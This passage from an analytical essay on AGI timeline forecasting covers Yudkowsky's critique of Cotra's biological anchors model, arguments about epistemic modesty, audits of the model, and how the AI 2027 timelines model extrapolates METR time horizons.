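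Yudkowsky's 2008 post contains most of his later complaint about long reports, but it also makes an exception that fits poorly with the 2021 dialogue. He wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers", and that where they do, even a weak numerical basis is likely to beat a vague feeling, because humans are terrible statisticians. Cotra's model mixes measured trends with intuitive weights, so the 2008 rule would support using only some parts of it. To reject the whole model, Yudkowsky needs his premise that ignorance of one factor invalidates the whole result, which holds only if nobody can put useful limits on that factor.

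The analogy with catching a ball also makes intuition look more reliable than it is here, because a fielder gets quick feedback and a forecaster of AGI does not. Although Yudkowsky prefers judgement to calculation, he expected little accuracy from it on this question. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he noted that people foresaw nuclear weapons and heavier-than-air flight but not that they would come in 1945 and 1903, and that two years beforehand some were saying each was fifty years off. He advised having a general policy that needs no more than two years' warning, and said that anyone who isn't watching the signs closely should expect even less.

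Kokotajlo objected that people need a distribution over dates anyway, for example to decide whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start. He thought Cotra's framework was the best available way to get one, though in his own use he replaced her six anchors with his own probabilities for the computation required. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who defended Yudkowsky in the comments, answered that Kokotajlo still had to know how much computation it takes to build AGI, and that removing the biology did not give him that information. Both points seem right. Someone choosing a five-year degree is acting on some view of the next five years, whether or not there is good evidence for it, and a policy of expecting two years' warning gives little help with that choice.

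### The missing comparison

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, said he had only skimmed the dialogue, but complained that Yudkowsky never said what he was comparing her method with. Christiano thought that anyone who claims a forecasting method has not worked should compare it with another available method. He had the impression that past forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well compared with the alternatives, although he said evidence could easily change his mind.

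Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the dialogue does try to point to an alternative but doesn't fully succeed. He had talked to a number of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and found that they do complicated things they can't easily explain. They might say that a method doesn't work but be unable to describe what they do instead, beyond "pay attention and build a model of these different factors". Habryka still found such remarks useful, and thought Yudkowsky had easily explained at least that much.

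Christiano accepted that a person can know of something better without being able to describe it precisely. But he held that "the trick that never works" is a claim about a track record, so it needs evidence of whether the trick has worked. Habryka's defence does not answer this objection. Superforecasters can be trusted even when they explain their forecasts poorly, because other people can look up their scores.

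The dialogue also contains little evidence from past forecasts. Besides Cotra's report, it covers Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the anonymous estimate of evolution's computation, and a forecast that Yudkowsky made at nineteen. By December 2021, only Moravec's date of 2010 and the teenage Yudkowsky's date of 2020 had passed, and commenters disputed whether 2010 was really Moravec's date for AGI. Kurzweil did not expect a $1,000 computer to match the brain until 2023, and the anonymous estimate did not include a year. Yudkowsky's arguments about why the method should fail may still be good, but "never works" implies more historical evidence than the dialogue provides.

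### Teaching a tacit method

Yudkowsky doubts that he can pass on his judgement in writing, so other people may be unable to learn it or check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and rationality, thought the dialogue form was an attempt to get around this problem. He commented that there is one short central message, that every short statement of it has failed so far, and that the text instead gives readers enough examples to build a copy of Yudkowsky's judgement in their own heads. Yudkowsky also asks readers to stop and find the flaw in one of Humbali's arguments before he explains it.

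The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) tried to state the "core thing". He wrote that certain methods consistently seem to provide firm contact with reality, especially to careful people, but consistently do not. His examples include the outside view, the median of what credible people have said, and formulas that split an unknown quantity into simpler-looking parts. Observations of falling objects or moving planets do provide that contact. On this reading, the mistake is to feel obliged to move a forecast towards 2050 because a respectable procedure produced that date. A forecaster could still run Cotra's model, but should treat its output as a fact about the model.

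Shimi thought this summary too abstract. As he understood Yudkowsky, forecasts can be properly grounded in what Shimi called "deep knowledge", an understanding of how a process works that lets people rule out ideas before an experiment has refuted them. On this reading, the specific fault in biological anchors is that they don't link the way evolution searched for intelligence to the way human researchers search for it, so studying evolution more carefully reveals nothing about the researchers.

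Shimi's version is more useful to a critic of Cotra because it identifies what is missing, which a modeller could then try to supply. He also argued that anyone who knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build AGI, and would therefore be very close to the end of the timeline. This seems too strong. Engineers can measure how a system improves with more computation without knowing how to build AGI, and a forecaster can extrapolate from those measurements, though the improvement may stop. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to Cotra's estimate of human size would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

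Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that there is no reason to expect a shortcut for checking one's judgement. He recommended learning a great many facts about the subject, learning enough about one's own brain to know how far to trust it in different areas, and continuing to do both. This is reasonable advice for a forecaster, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two forecasters who have both followed it.

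### The backtest

Yudkowsky also proposed a test of Cotra's model against the past. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years, he reasoned, then older methods with a moderate amount of extra computation should match newer ones. He drew out three consequences:

| Modern result | Methods allowed | Extra computation the model seems to imply |
|---|---|---|
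| The language model GPT-2 (2019) | Those known by 2017, before the transformer network design | About 2 times |
| Professional-level Go, as played by AlphaGo | Those of 2006 | 8–16 times |
| Any feat of deep learning in 2021 | Those from before deep learning, around 2006 | About 50 times |

He considered these plainly false. In 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and more computation did not reliably improve results. He cites a winning entry from 2007 in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which averaged 107 separate models. A modern researcher would ask why the team did not train one much larger model, but at the time nobody had a standard way to get better results from doing so.

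In the dialogue, OpenPhil insists that its model fits the past very well, but in place of an explanation Yudkowsky inserts a note that he cannot predict what OpenPhil will say. Cotra supplied an explanation in the comments. To define the "compute requirement" for a given year, she imagines a good research team about the size of AlphaGo's, starting that year with as much money as it wants and working for perhaps two to five years. The requirement is the computation the team would buy under the cheapest plan that succeeds. It does not assume that year's methods stay fixed, because the team could invent new ones. She thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years early with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she was unsure of the exact ratios.

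This answers the literal version of the test, using a definition that was already in Cotra's 2020 report. But it also makes the model harder to test, because nobody can go back and give a team in 2006 unlimited money. Cotra called the definition convoluted and said it was the best she could do after about ten hours' thought. Yudkowsky had worried that people adjust the informal parameters in such models, knowingly or not, once they know what happened, and the imaginary team leaves plenty of room for that.

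People can still run old chess programs. Christiano used experiments by the researcher Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern engine. Modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by far more than 1,000 times. Over about two decades, the algorithmic gain means that the computation needed halved about every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra's rate. But when Christiano considered the standard of 2015 instead, software looked far more important, because the old algorithms basically could not reach that standard with any amount of hardware.

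An exchange rate between algorithms and computation therefore exists only for tasks that the old method could already do. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, proposed that each algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. If researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time, overall progress can look smooth even though no single method would have sustained it. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship should persist across very different algorithms, and Xu's account does not guarantee that it will. The backtest shows that Cotra's halving time depends on a steady supply of inventions that nobody has made yet, though it does not refute the number itself.

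### "Useless" and "too late"

Yudkowsky says that Cotra's calculation carries almost no information, and also that it predictably gives too late a date. These complaints are hard to reconcile, and OpenPhil objects that he has to choose between them. If something like the model's method would work, and researchers will probably find one that needs less computation, then 2050 is a rough upper limit, which is informative. If the method might not work at all, then 2050 is not an upper limit, but he also has no grounds for calling it too late.

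Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position. He now holds that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to think that Open Philanthropy's timelines are too long.

Yudkowsky's claim that the median was too late needs different evidence from his claim that the calculation was useless. If AGI arrives well before 2050, he will have been right about the median, but a sensible model with a wide distribution can have a median that turns out to be late. To show that the calculation was useless, he would need evidence that people who relied on models of this kind forecast no better than people who ignored them.

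## Modest epistemology: should doubt move a forecaster towards other people's numbers?

Someone who fully trusts neither Cotra's calculation nor Yudkowsky's judgement may look for a compromise. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050 but might be wrong, and Open Philanthropy had put serious work into its estimate, so perhaps he should have moved his own at least part of the way towards 2050. This argument relies on a general rule about what to do when competent people disagree, not on any view about computation or algorithms. Yudkowsky had written a book-length attack on that rule four years earlier.

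### When to expect other people to be right

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asks when people should think they can do something unusually well. The modest answer is that they can't expect to, since they may be deluding themselves about being better than other people. His opening example, which he admits is cherry-picked, is a draft paper in which he refused to treat Japan's growth rate as typical of a developed economy, because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could claim to know this, given that Japan also had an ageing population and heavy regulation, and Yudkowsky was not an economist.

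Yudkowsky answered with an argument about incentives. A trader who spots an error in the price of Microsoft shares can make a fortune from it, and the trading corrects the error. He therefore wouldn't trust his own opinion over the market's on next month's share price. But nobody outside the Bank of Japan could correct its policy or profit from knowing better, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. He concluded that the bank might or might not be competent, so ordinary evidence would be enough to convince him that it had made a mistake. His evidence was that some economics bloggers said it had, that he had seen their earlier predictions come true, and that their reasoning made sense to him.

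Less than a month after the exchange with John, the bank came under new leadership and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP, which had been trending down, then grew by 2.3%. One commenter on the book doubted that the old policy had been a clear blunder. Between 1992 and 2007, Japan's GDP per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and unemployment had never risen above 5.6%. Growth right after a policy change is also weak evidence that the change caused it.

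Another commenter pointed out that a modest person could have reached the same verdict by siding with the economists who had good records. This objection is more damaging to the example, because Yudkowsky was also deferring to others. His reasons were largely reasons for trusting certain bloggers over a central bank.

The argument about incentives gives a published AGI timeline much less authority than a share price, because nobody in 2021 could make a quick fortune by correcting a forecast of 2050. But nobody was quickly correcting Yudkowsky's forecast either, so the argument shows only that Open Philanthropy could easily be wrong, not whether he was any more likely to be right. He knew that people could misuse this way of thinking, and warns in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, that sloppy reasoners can always dismiss physicists as part of a broken academic system: "You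 will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

### A defence of causal models

One chapter of the book comes close to defending models against intuition, which may surprise readers who know only the 2021 dialogue. In the chapter, Yudkowsky recounts three conversations with people who, he thought, had become afraid of having theories at all. He warns that his account is biased.

- A technically trained supporter of MIRI objected when Yudkowsky asked to see the code for AI experiments before hearing the results. Yudkowsky wanted to predict the results and so test his own foresight. He suspected that the supporter heard this as a wish to predict instead of experimenting.
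- A startup founder wanted to show users an early version of a product as soon as possible. Yudkowsky predicted that they wouldn't want it, because it was not the best tool available for any task they had. The founder seemed to think that nobody could usefully work this out beforehand.
- Another founder, whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes", did not expect his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry. Yudkowsky replied that customers would use this product quite differently, and asked how many of them would actually benefit from it.

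Each time, Yudkowsky advised building a model of the causes, predicting something from it and dropping the model if the prediction failed. He knew of Tetlock's finding that political experts who rely on one big theory forecast worse, but thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. A person who makes no predictions in advance learns less from each experiment. As in 2008, he accepted the outside view for familiar tasks, such as Christmas shopping.

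He also had an answer to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own set of similar cases. He thought both sides have to examine causes to decide which similarities matter. For example, whether AGI belongs with past accelerations in economic growth or with failed prophecies of a new world depends on what would make AGI change the world, and counting more growth spurts or prophecies won't settle that.

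So in 2017 Yudkowsky thought that even very rough and uncertain models were often worth building. His later complaint that Cotra's model made no bold near-term predictions fits this view well. His advice to throw the model out fits less well, since the model was rough, uncertain and open about its assumptions, and other people could test some of its parts. He would presumably reply that a model of the wrong quantity isn't worth repairing. But he also fell short of his own standard when he would not name a year in 2021, since in 2017 he had wanted his predictions on record so that he could be shown wrong.

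### The rule behind modesty

Modesty has some support in mathematics. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same prior beliefs cannot keep disagreeing if both know that they disagree, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson later showed that something similar holds under weaker assumptions. If two people trust each other's reasoning, fully understand each other's arguments and still disagree about a fact, at least one of them has made a mistake, though the theorem doesn't show which one.

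Yudkowsky accepts this result, but thinks few pairs of people meet its conditions. He gives himself and a colleague, Anna Salamon, as an example of a pair who did. He wanted to write a careful script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). Salamon heard his reasons and still thought they should find volunteers and improvise. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed miserably. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. An outsider who went by track records would have backed Yudkowsky, because his was more impressive at the time.

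Yudkowsky objects to treating everyone this way by default. Under modesty, as he reconstructs it, people must place themselves in a very broad class, such as "people who think they reason well", and assume they are as fallible as its average member. They must ignore anything that sets them apart, since crackpots also think they are special. But probability theory requires people to use all their evidence, and Yudkowsky argues that ignoring some of it leads to absurd results. Suppose that a third of the moments when people don't think they are dreaming occur during sleep. The modest rule would then imply a one in three chance that you are asleep as you read this, even though people who are awake can usually tell that they are. Dreamers may be unable to tell that they are asleep, but that doesn't make waking people equally unreliable.

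This refutes the rule as he states it, but few people may hold it in that form. One commenter noted that advocates of modesty recommend self-doubt to particular people on particular kinds of question, which requires no general rule. Yudkowsky's treatment of Salamon follows that pattern. Recommending self-doubt about the date of AGI also seems reasonable, since nobody has shown much skill at predicting it.

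In *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines his critic as a character called Pat Modesto. In 2010, Pat finds him writing a Harry Potter story about a character who reasons well, and asks how much good the average story of this kind does. A masked stranger then describes the real story's success by 2014, when it was the most reviewed of more than 500,000 stories on its site and had at least 15 million page views. The Yudkowsky of 2010 gives himself about a 10% chance of doing at least that well, while Pat considers 0.1% extremely generous.

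Yudkowsky suspects that people like Pat express disbelief by picking whichever reference class predicts failure. He also says that if a person doesn't belong to a reference class, its members' average result is a poor guide to his own, but that doesn't make him better than they are.

If both men had written down their numbers in 2010, the story's success would have favoured Yudkowsky's estimate by a hundred to one, because he gave it a hundred times the probability Pat did. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014 and supplied both numbers himself, so the success is not evidence of that kind. He says that he would worry about hindsight. A writer also has some control over the result, because he can work to improve the story, and a forecaster of AGI does not have that control.

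### Lewis's case for deferring

Gregory Lewis, who then worked on catastrophic biological risks, defended a much stronger form of modesty (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017). He argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other epistemic peer, meaning someone as likely as you to be right about the question.

Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who have shared all their reasons and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam gives it a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice gives it 0.4. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either, so the outsider's best guess is 0.6. Adam knows everything the outsider knows about how reliable he and Beatrice are, so Lewis thinks Adam should also say 0.6. If Adam then moves back towards 0.8 because of the shape of the leaves, he counts the leaves twice, because he already used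 them to reach 0.8.

Lewis adds a statistical argument. If people's estimates are centred on the truth and their errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Averaging ten people's estimates cuts it to about a third of one person's error, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. AGI forecasts fit these assumptions badly, since forecasters read one another's work and may share mistakes.

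Averaging can also go wrong when people have different evidence. Lewis acknowledges this with an example from Hal Finney, a software developer whom Yudkowsky cites as an extreme defender of modesty. Two coins both land heads. One person learns how the first coin landed and another learns how the second landed, and each truthfully reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but after hearing the other's report, either person can work out that the answer is 100%, because anyone who had seen a tail would have said zero. Lewis expects a more precise rule to give roughly the same results as averaging in ordinary cases.

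His most useful suggestion for forecasters is to keep two numbers. The credence, or degree of belief, "by my lights" comes from a person's own view of the evidence, while the credence "all things considered" also allows for what other people think. Adam's would be 0.8 and 0.6. Lewis recommends acting on the second number but usually publishing the first, because other people can't combine opinions that already contain one another. Suppose Beatrice adopts 0.6 and reports only that. If a third person whose own view is 0.4 consults her and Adam, the average of the three is 0.6 instead of about 0.53, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times.

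A timeline can mislead readers in the same way. If several people at one organisation each adjust towards their colleagues and then publish what they believe, an outsider may mistake their close agreement for several independent estimates. Lewis's distinction also means that forecasters don't have to give up a line of research to be modest. Yudkowsky could have kept arguing for early dates as his own view of the evidence while planning around somewhat later ones.

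An obvious objection to Lewis's view is that most of the philosophers he looked at reject a modesty as strong as his, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He replies that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, and proposes being modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant.

Lewis is more persuasive about people who reject expert opinion. Showing that experts are biased isn't enough, because the critic may have the same biases and know less. His impression, for which he gives no count, was that the admired contrarians he had watched were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. If so, it makes sense to seriously investigate a contrarian's idea without adopting it.

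### Who counts as a peer

Deferring to experts on AGI requires deciding who they are. Lewis discusses a similar problem from the early 1940s, when someone might have asked whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Which group to trust depends on whether the question is about explosives or physics. Lewis admits that judging this begins to look like the inside view that modesty was meant to replace.

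On AGI, a forecaster could defer to machine learning researchers, economists who study growth, people with good records on short-range questions, or the few who have spent years on timelines, among others. These groups may disagree, and a forecaster who picks one is already assuming something about what the date depends on. Lewis says that where experts are this divided and nobody can tell which camp is better, a modest person should have little confidence in any answer. That would rule out confidence in Yudkowsky's early dates, but it also wouldn't give a reason to prefer 2050.

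In the comments on Lewis's essay, Carl Shulman took a position between the two men. He thought Yudkowsky assumed too readily that institutions and academic fields were broken, and should check more carefully for good reasons behind what they do. But he also thought that telling who is a peer on a question takes a lot of information, and that getting it often means studying the question itself. His example was the dispute over how to interpret quantum mechanics. Physicists in each camp publish their arguments and don't claim to have secret ones, so an outsider can find out whether the side he disagrees with knows something he has missed. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done that work on quantum mechanics but not on nutrition.

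Shulman's advice is practical here because Cotra published her reasoning too. Her answer to Yudkowsky's backtest, for example, rested on a definition that was already in her report. If he had found it, he could still have rejected 2050, but he would have known more precisely what he was rejecting.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner also recommend a balance, advising people to start with how often events of a given kind happen and then adjust for the details of the case. This works well when forecasters can agree on where to start. With AGI they disagree about the starting point, so two people can both follow this advice and forecast dates decades apart.

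### Humbali's demand

Yudkowsky returned to the subject of modesty in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through Humbali, a character he introduces as Pat Modesto's cousin. Humbali first takes Moravec's prediction of 2010 as his base rate. By 2006 he has replaced it with the estimate of how much computation evolution used, and he dismisses his earlier enthusiasm as a youthful mistake. In the last part he defends Open Philanthropy's prediction of 2050. A forecaster who deferred to Humbali out of humility each time would have moved towards three very different predictions.

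Humbali's argument in 2021 uses the entropy of a probability distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Open Philanthropy does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that if Yudkowsky admits he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely, which would move his median later, towards 2050.

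Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Someone might arrive at it by noting that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that it will need about as long again. This forecast has far higher entropy than Open Philanthropy's, but it also implies a chance of roughly 99% that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who said so would sound overconfident. A distribution can be very spread out over time and still imply near certainty about the next century. A forecaster can also always spread the probability over more years, so there is no natural place to stop.

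A simple calculation shows what doubt does to a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2031, which happens to be the figure Cotra's model gives for transformative AI, and then decides to put some weight, w, on an alternative:

> blended chance = (1 − w) × own forecast + w × alternative

One alternative is a constant 4% chance of AGI each year from 2021. The chance of no AGI in ten years is then 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, so the chance of AGI by 2031 is about 34%. Another is the forecast with the 50,000-year median, which gives about a 0.01% chance by 2031 if the yearly chance is constant.

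| Weight on the alternative | Blended with 4% a year | Blended with a median 50,000 years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 9% |
| 50% | 22% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% | 1% |

Greater doubt moves a forecast further, but the direction depends on the alternative forecast it is blended with. Cotra's model gives a 78% chance by 2100. An even blend with the 50,000-year forecast cuts this to about 39%, which moves the median from 2052 to some time after 2100. An even blend with the 4% forecast, whose own median is 2038, makes the median earlier instead. So to get from "you might be wrong" to "you should move towards 2050", Humbali first needs an argument about AI for why 2050 is the right fallback.

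He may still be right about the direction in some cases. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2031, only an alternative with a yearly chance of more than about 6.7% would raise that figure. Both alternatives in the table and Cotra's model would lower it. Taking other views into account will therefore often make very early forecasts later. Yudkowsky did not state his probabilities, so nobody can calculate how far this would have moved him.

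When his argument about entropy fails, Humbali asks Yudkowsky to move towards other people's opinions just because they are other people's. Yudkowsky asks which people, and whether he should poll everyone on Earth. Humbali proposes himself and the people he spends time with, whom he calls "credible". The exchange is a caricature, but Lewis also struggled with whose opinions to count in the case of explosives. Yudkowsky says that he does not yet regard Humbali as a peer, and that reading Open Philanthropy's report did not change his estimate at all.

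Ignoring the report completely needs more justification than refusing to move halfway towards its forecast. Lewis compares a layman's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can see the atomic clock learns almost nothing from the sundial, but the sundial is useful to someone who can't. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an atomic clock. He treats Cotra's model as something closer to a stopped clock, which a person can ignore without having a better one, because its reading has nothing to do with the time.

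Part of his reason is a rule he attributes to Charles Platt, that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years after the date of the forecast. The report came out in 2020 and forecast 2050. If its method would have produced "thirty years" whatever the evidence, the result deserves no weight. The OpenPhil character objects that the report tries to show its method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years. If that is right, the match with Platt's rule is a coincidence. Yudkowsky answers only that people keep trying this and it never works, which doesn't address the objection.

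At the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky says he is not claiming that Open Philanthropy argues like Humbali. He invented Humbali after meeting one effective altruist who seemed puzzled, and even offended, that he had not moved his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. As far as he could tell, the organisation had mostly kept to arguments about AI, which he calls a more dignified stance than his own. Someone can therefore accept all his arguments against modesty and still base a forecast on Cotra's model, if they have examined its assumptions and found them reasonable.

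## Do published models expose assumptions and help groups reason?

Outsiders can usefully examine Cotra's assumptions only if they can find the ones that matter. Defenders of explicit models say they can, because a written model lets people see where they disagree, enter their own numbers, and check for mistakes. Outsiders have audited Cotra's model and a more famous one from 2025, so there is now some evidence about how well this works.

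### What Karnofsky used the model for

Karnofsky said that, apart from trust in other people's judgment, biological anchors was the biggest input to his views on timelines. But in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he described the report as a tool for informing a timeline rather than generating one. His own median was about 2060, ten years later than Cotra's, and he knew several people who had used the same analysis and had medians 15 years away or less.

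He explained on Cold Takes how he arrived at 2060. According to the model, developers could by then afford almost any training run they might plausibly need, so he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived. On most topics he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% here because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with anyone who said 25% or 75%.

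Karnofsky didn't use a formula to arrive at that reduction of 10 to 15 percentage points, but he said that he had made it and roughly how large it was, so readers who reject the burden-of-proof argument can undo it. Disclosing the adjustment also makes it easier to challenge. One commenter on his reply argued that the burden runs the other way when someone has to decide what to do, since people who wrongly assume a distant date will be unprepared.

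Karnofsky had described this style of reasoning in a 2014 essay, *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking*. A sequence thinker breaks a question into steps, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several angles and limits how far any one angle, especially an uncertain one, can move the conclusion. Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for making decisions, though he valued sequence thinking for exploring and discussing ideas. He treated Cotra's calculation, which is an example of sequence thinking, as one of several angles on AI timelines.

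This protects Karnofsky from some of what worried Yudkowsky, because one bad step in the calculation isn't enough to lead him to a bad conclusion. But he does the final weighing in his head, so if someone found an error that had shifted the model's median by a decade, nobody could work out how far his own median should move.

Open Philanthropy tried to reduce that problem with guidance on "reasoning transparency", which Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 after moving there from MIRI. He asks writers to say which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. Cotra's admission that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress is a good example of the last two. The first is harder to do, because a modeller may not know which considerations matter most.

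Karnofsky's reply also shows how a written model can narrow a dispute. Yudkowsky had said that the kind of system Cotra described would probably not reach human intelligence at any size. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT design to work either, but he thought something fairly close to it was a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further work, so he read the 2020 estimate as a soft upper bound. They therefore disagreed about a fairly definite claim that larger AI systems would provide evidence on.

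Karnofsky treated Yudkowsky's analogy with the brain's 20 watts in the same way. He said a forecast based on power would interest him if AI performance rose systematically with the power used for computing, if that power were only now nearing the brain's, and if no better measure were available. Someone who still finds the analogy convincing can say which of these conditions computation fails to meet.

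But Karnofsky wrote that his post did not address Yudkowsky's most general objection, that a respectable method can seem to be in contact with reality when it isn't, and that he might return to it. Commenters had called this objection the "meta-level core thing". His reply corrects Yudkowsky's description of the report in several places but leaves open whether this kind of forecasting works at all.

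### Keeping the framework and replacing the anchors

Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who accepted the model's structure but rejected its inputs. He replaced Cotra's anchors with probabilities he formed by asking what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and twelve more orders of magnitude of computation.

As a simplified example, suppose one person thinks AGI needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, and another thinks it needs twelve. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the first expects AGI around 2031, about 11 years after GPT-3, and the second around 2042, about 22 years after. They can then argue about what a training run a million times larger than GPT-3's could do, rather than about the two dates, which neither can observe yet. They will see some of the answer as training runs approach that size.

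*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* raises a fair objection to giving Cotra much credit for this. Estimating the computation that AGI requires is the hard part, and Kokotajlo had to do that himself. He kept mostly the arithmetic that turns a requirement into a date. That arithmetic is still useful because it let him and Cotra trace the gap between their dates to one distribution, but they could not use it to determine whose distribution was better.

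Kokotajlo did not derive his best-known date from the framework either. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, his colleague Eli Lifland recalled why Kokotajlo's median in early 2024 was 2027. Kokotajlo felt that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Developers had not yet scaled up training on such tasks very much, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also couldn't think of a benchmark that looked likely to last beyond 2027 if the trends continued. He was thinking in orders of magnitude, as Cotra's report does, but he chose the date by judgement.

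### Two audits of the 2020 model

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model depended on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford even an absurd method such as re-running evolution, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. Alexander replies in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this was only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. The comparison is too generous to Cotra, since Moore's law is far more likely to fail than a meteor is to strike.

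Her growth rates suggest that nostalgebraist was partly right. They make computation about 4,000 times cheaper between 2020 and 2050, which accounts for 3.6 of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows. Higher spending accounts for more than that. After 2050, however, spending and algorithms have largely reached the limits she set, so most of the remaining growth must come from cheaper chips. The objection therefore weakens the case for the model's 78% chance by 2100 more than the case for its median.

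Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right about the more general point that a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two parameters. The anchors took up much of the report and attracted much of the criticism, but the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Alexander notes that deleting all of them except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates. Nostalgebraist had also warned readers, almost as an aside, about the forecast of algorithmic progress. He welcomed Cotra's openness about how little research lay behind it, but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

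Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised a structural flaw in Cotra's model that made its errors hard to spot. She had entered quantities such as the halving time of computing prices as single numbers, when she could have given each a range that changed over time. Her distribution looked very wide because she was unsure about the requirement, but it left out most of her uncertainty about the growth rate, to which the date is more sensitive. Alexander suggests that with ranges, a formal sensitivity analysis, which checks how far the answer moves when one parameter changes, might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

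Hobbhahn also rebuilt the forecast. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he explains that he first listed his disagreements with the report, then adjusted the model to reflect them and found that it gave earlier dates. The order matters because someone who wants an earlier date can always find parameters that produce one. In December 2023 he added that even the aggressive version of his model now looked too slow, and that his own median was 2030 or earlier.

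Readers found a weak parameter and a missing source of uncertainty, and at least one of them recalculated the date, as defenders of explicit models say readers can do. Even so, 2050 was the number that most people remembered.

### How the AI 2027 timelines model works

The most detailed audit is of a different model, a forecast released with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025 with several research supplements, including this forecast. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic worked on the forecast, and its code is public. It estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. This is an earlier milestone than AGI.

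The simpler of the model's two methods starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on software tasks and then checks which of the tasks an AI can do. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The best system in early 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The model extrapolates this horizon until it reaches the length each forecaster thinks a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland chose ten years.

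The forecasters gave a little over 40% of their probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. They gave about as much to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Their central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months. In the superexponential case, the time needed for n doublings is

> months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

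As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total can never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. An unlimited number of doublings fits into less than four years. The two curves look alike at first and then separate very quickly:

| Time since the start | Horizon if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
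| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about 5 working years |
| 3½ years | 160 hours | 14 million hours, or about 6,800 working years |
| 3¾ years | 256 hours | infinite |

The model shortens the wait further because it assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. It also adds some months for the superhuman coder to become cheap and fast enough.

The second method, which the forecasters preferred, starts with a guess at when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It extends the time horizon from there to a lower threshold, then adds the forecasters' estimates of how long AI will take to close several further gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

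### What titotal found

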